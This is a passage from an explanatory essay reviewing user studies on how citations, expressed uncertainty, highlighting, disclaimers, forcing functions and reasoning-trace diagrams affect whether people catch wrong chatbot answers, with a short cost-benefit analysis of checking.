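A link saves users the trouble of finding evidence, although they still have to read it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, links helped participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but most participants never clicked on a link.

Links can also raise trust even when no one reads the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some citations led to relevant web pages, while others were random, leading to pages from another participant's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust further. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

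The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for ChatGPT's finished answers and attaching the top results, so the answers didn't come from those pages, either. The links can still help a reader verify an answer, which fits Fok and Weld's point that faithfulness isn't essential.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. This may overstate how many sources they read, because hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as checking it. Participants who checked trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it. The study measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

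Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded checking more precisely in *The Decision to Verify*, using a browser extension that logged the pages people visited. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which non-primates first showed they could recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, and people could consult any other source. They still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones.

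Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some checked everything and others nothing. The inequality suggests that both habits are wasteful, because people should focus on checking answers that are likely to be wrong or would have serious consequences if they were. People in the experiment had little reason to be selective, though, because they received £0.10 for each question they answered and mistakes had no serious consequences.

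Checking doesn't guarantee a better answer. In the same study, people who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. Yazan and colleagues also cite experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading news stories. A link to the relevant passage of a reliable source would reduce this risk, but only if the source supports the answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support its answers.

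Sohn and colleagues combined citations with expressed doubt. In a pilot study, six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot and could click a button to view the source for each answer. They clicked it 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. After viewing the source, they accepted about 58% of answers when the source supported them and 16% when it was unrelated.

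This is how doubt and links ought to work together, since doubt gives people more reason to check and a link makes checking easier. But six people are far too few to establish it, and the printed figures are hard to explain. They imply that people who didn't open the source accepted nearly all the answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but Sohn and colleagues report acceptance by whether the source matched, not by whether the answer was right. The study is therefore evidence that doubt leads to more checking, but not that it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier medical experiment, first-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system.

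### Highlights, disclaimers and missing answers

Highlighting could reduce the work further by showing readers which words to check. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared highlighting with two other ways to discourage blind acceptance. Each of 400 people answered two law-school logic questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o advice that the researchers had made either right or wrong, and answered again.

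One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw pink shading on words the model had given a probability below about 61%, and red shading on those below about 37%. A fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the difference between the first two, a simple measure of discrimination.

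| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and unstated answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the correct advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the first column divided by the second. None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy.

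The disclaimer's success is surprising because the disclaimer appeared with both right and wrong advice. It may have prompted people to recheck the logic, which they could do without outside information. But the result could also be luck. Bo and colleagues compared each of the three designs with ordinary advice on 12 measures, and one or two of those 36 comparisons would probably look significant by chance. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the same measure in the jar task.

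When the advice on the jars left its answer unstated, people mostly became more cautious. The researchers left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to do some arithmetic to find the suggested number. The share who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice would have helped, and from 85% to 57% when it wouldn't. Relative to the time they had taken to answer alone, people also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw the ordinary version.

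Highlighting also slowed people down, and they rated the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring. It increased agreement with the model in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues but reduced reliance in this one, so the direction of its effect seems to depend on the task or the design. Neither experiment found that it helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The disclaimer took almost no extra time, but people found the advice less helpful with it.

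### Asking users to answer first

Designers can also use "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a pause before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion, with 199 people and a simulated AI, not a language model. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a suitable replacement for it. Some answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's suggestion, others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click to see it. The comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table gives the results for picking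 the ingredient to replace.

| Participants | Correct, all questions | Correct when AI was wrong | Followed AI when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Immediate explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing functions | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people who had no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so the averages imply that people followed its right suggestions about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with a forcing function. The gap between following right and wrong suggestions therefore grew from about 8 points to 19, which suggests that forcing functions made people better at telling the two apart as well as more cautious. Overall accuracy barely changed because the small loss on right suggestions, which were three times as common,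 offset most of the gain on wrong ones.

The three versions didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. People found the forcing functions more complex to use. Buçinca and colleagues report that the forcing functions were more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thought than to people who don't. This difference was clearest for the whole task, which included choosing the replacement. When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions made both groups much better at picking the ingredient to replace.

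Later tests are less encouraging. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing any advice, yet people who then saw ordinary advice on the logic questions switched to wrong advice 56% of the time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing functions reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. In another study it cites, showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution worked better. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a complete solution gives people more to check.

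### Diagrams of a reasoning trace

Some displays are designed to make the trace itself easier to follow. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem, reaching a first answer and checking it. Users see a one-sentence summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and another arranges them as a timeline.

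Eighteen people, eleven of them from computer science or engineering, used both versions and the raw text, with a different problem each time.

| Measure (medians unless stated) | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality of participant's summary (0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
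| Workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Judged the model's answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The diagrams improved some kinds of comprehension and made the work feel easier, but they did not significantly change how long people took. People were also far more accurate at estimating how much of the trace was checking, but only because the diagrams displayed that number. Some were surprised by the amount of checking, and one noticed that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models often continue writing after they have reached an answer.

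The experiment found no sign that the diagrams helped people judge answers, though it could hardly have detected a benefit. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so readers can work out the total of 72 without the trace. The diagrams might help with problems too hard to solve alone. They also have the weaknesses of other reasoning summaries, since a second model writes the labels. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the trace accurately represents the model's computation.

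### What people prefer

Seventeen of the eighteen participants preferred one of the diagrams to the raw text, although nearly all of them judged the answers correctly whichever display they used. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they trusted and liked more. A company that chooses displays by customer ratings could therefore drop the ones that help people catch errors.

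People's opinions of a display can also change with use. In *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker describe a program that estimates how positive or negative a person's writing is. One version showed only an overall meter, and another also coloured each word by its effect on the estimate. The 100 people who tried both expected the coloured version to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and conflicted with their simple ideas of how the program worked.

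Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simple feedback that hides possible errors and offering more detail later. Showing detail on request makes sense for chatbots, because few people want to read every source. But chatbots shouldn't hide errors, because a visible error may be the user's best clue that an answer is wrong.

Users might accept the effort of checking more easily if chatbots asked for it less often. A product could require users to give their own answer first, or to open a source, only when it estimates that its answer is uncertain or when a mistake would be serious. That estimate would have to be reasonably good, and the product would have to recognize when a mistake would be serious, which the question may not show. For example, someone asking about a drug dose may not mention that the patient is a child.

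### When a layperson can't check

These designs all rely on users to recognize a right answer when they see the evidence. Fok and Weld note that verification requires knowledge of the task. They cite research on groups, which found that members who can't solve a problem must still know enough to recognize a correct solution. For example, a tenant may find the sentence that a chatbot cites from a housing law but not know that another section overrides it.

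If a check finds only a share $d$ of errors, it pays when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

Suppose the tenant would notice one error in five. If the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would mean a loss of 50, checking prevents an average loss of 1, so it isn't worthwhile even if the effort is equivalent to a loss of 3. Checking could also do harm if finding the cited sentence convinces the tenant that a wrong answer is right.

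An expert would find more errors but usually costs more. If a lawyer charges 100 and would find every error, checking an answer that has a 10% chance of being wrong is worth the fee only when a mistake would cost more than 1,000. If the chatbot marks its answer as uncertain and the chance of error is 25%, that threshold falls to 400. Asking a pharmacist a free question is worthwhile even when much less is at stake.

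Experts make mistakes too. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the rate of diagnostic error in medicine at around 10–15%. An expert who sees the chatbot's answer first may also be drawn towards it, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people make better decisions when they form their own judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation. Asking a doctor the original question is therefore probably better than asking whether the chatbot's answer looks right.

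In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who consulted another AI system to check an answer were more accurate. How much this helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions, and 98.8% of those shared answers are right. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question, but only 90% of the shared answers are right. Models that have learned the same misconception from similar text will be closer to the second case on that question, and a user can't tell this from their agreement alone.

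A published track record can replace some of the understanding that users lack. Fok and Weld argue that it is reasonable to rely on whoever is more likely to be right, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure. But someone who always accepts the AI's answers can't do better than the AI alone, and the record doesn't show which answers are wrong.

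Records are more useful when they show when a system tends to fail. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who usually leave a camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow. Separate error rates for different kinds of question, as in the earlier example, could help a chatbot's users in the same way.

A record of a model's accuracy on test questions can mislead if the questions differ from what people ask, if they were in the model's training data, or if the company has since changed the model. Someone must also have established the right answers. This is feasible for drug interactions but much harder for advice on whether to accept a settlement, because a good decision can still turn out badly and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.
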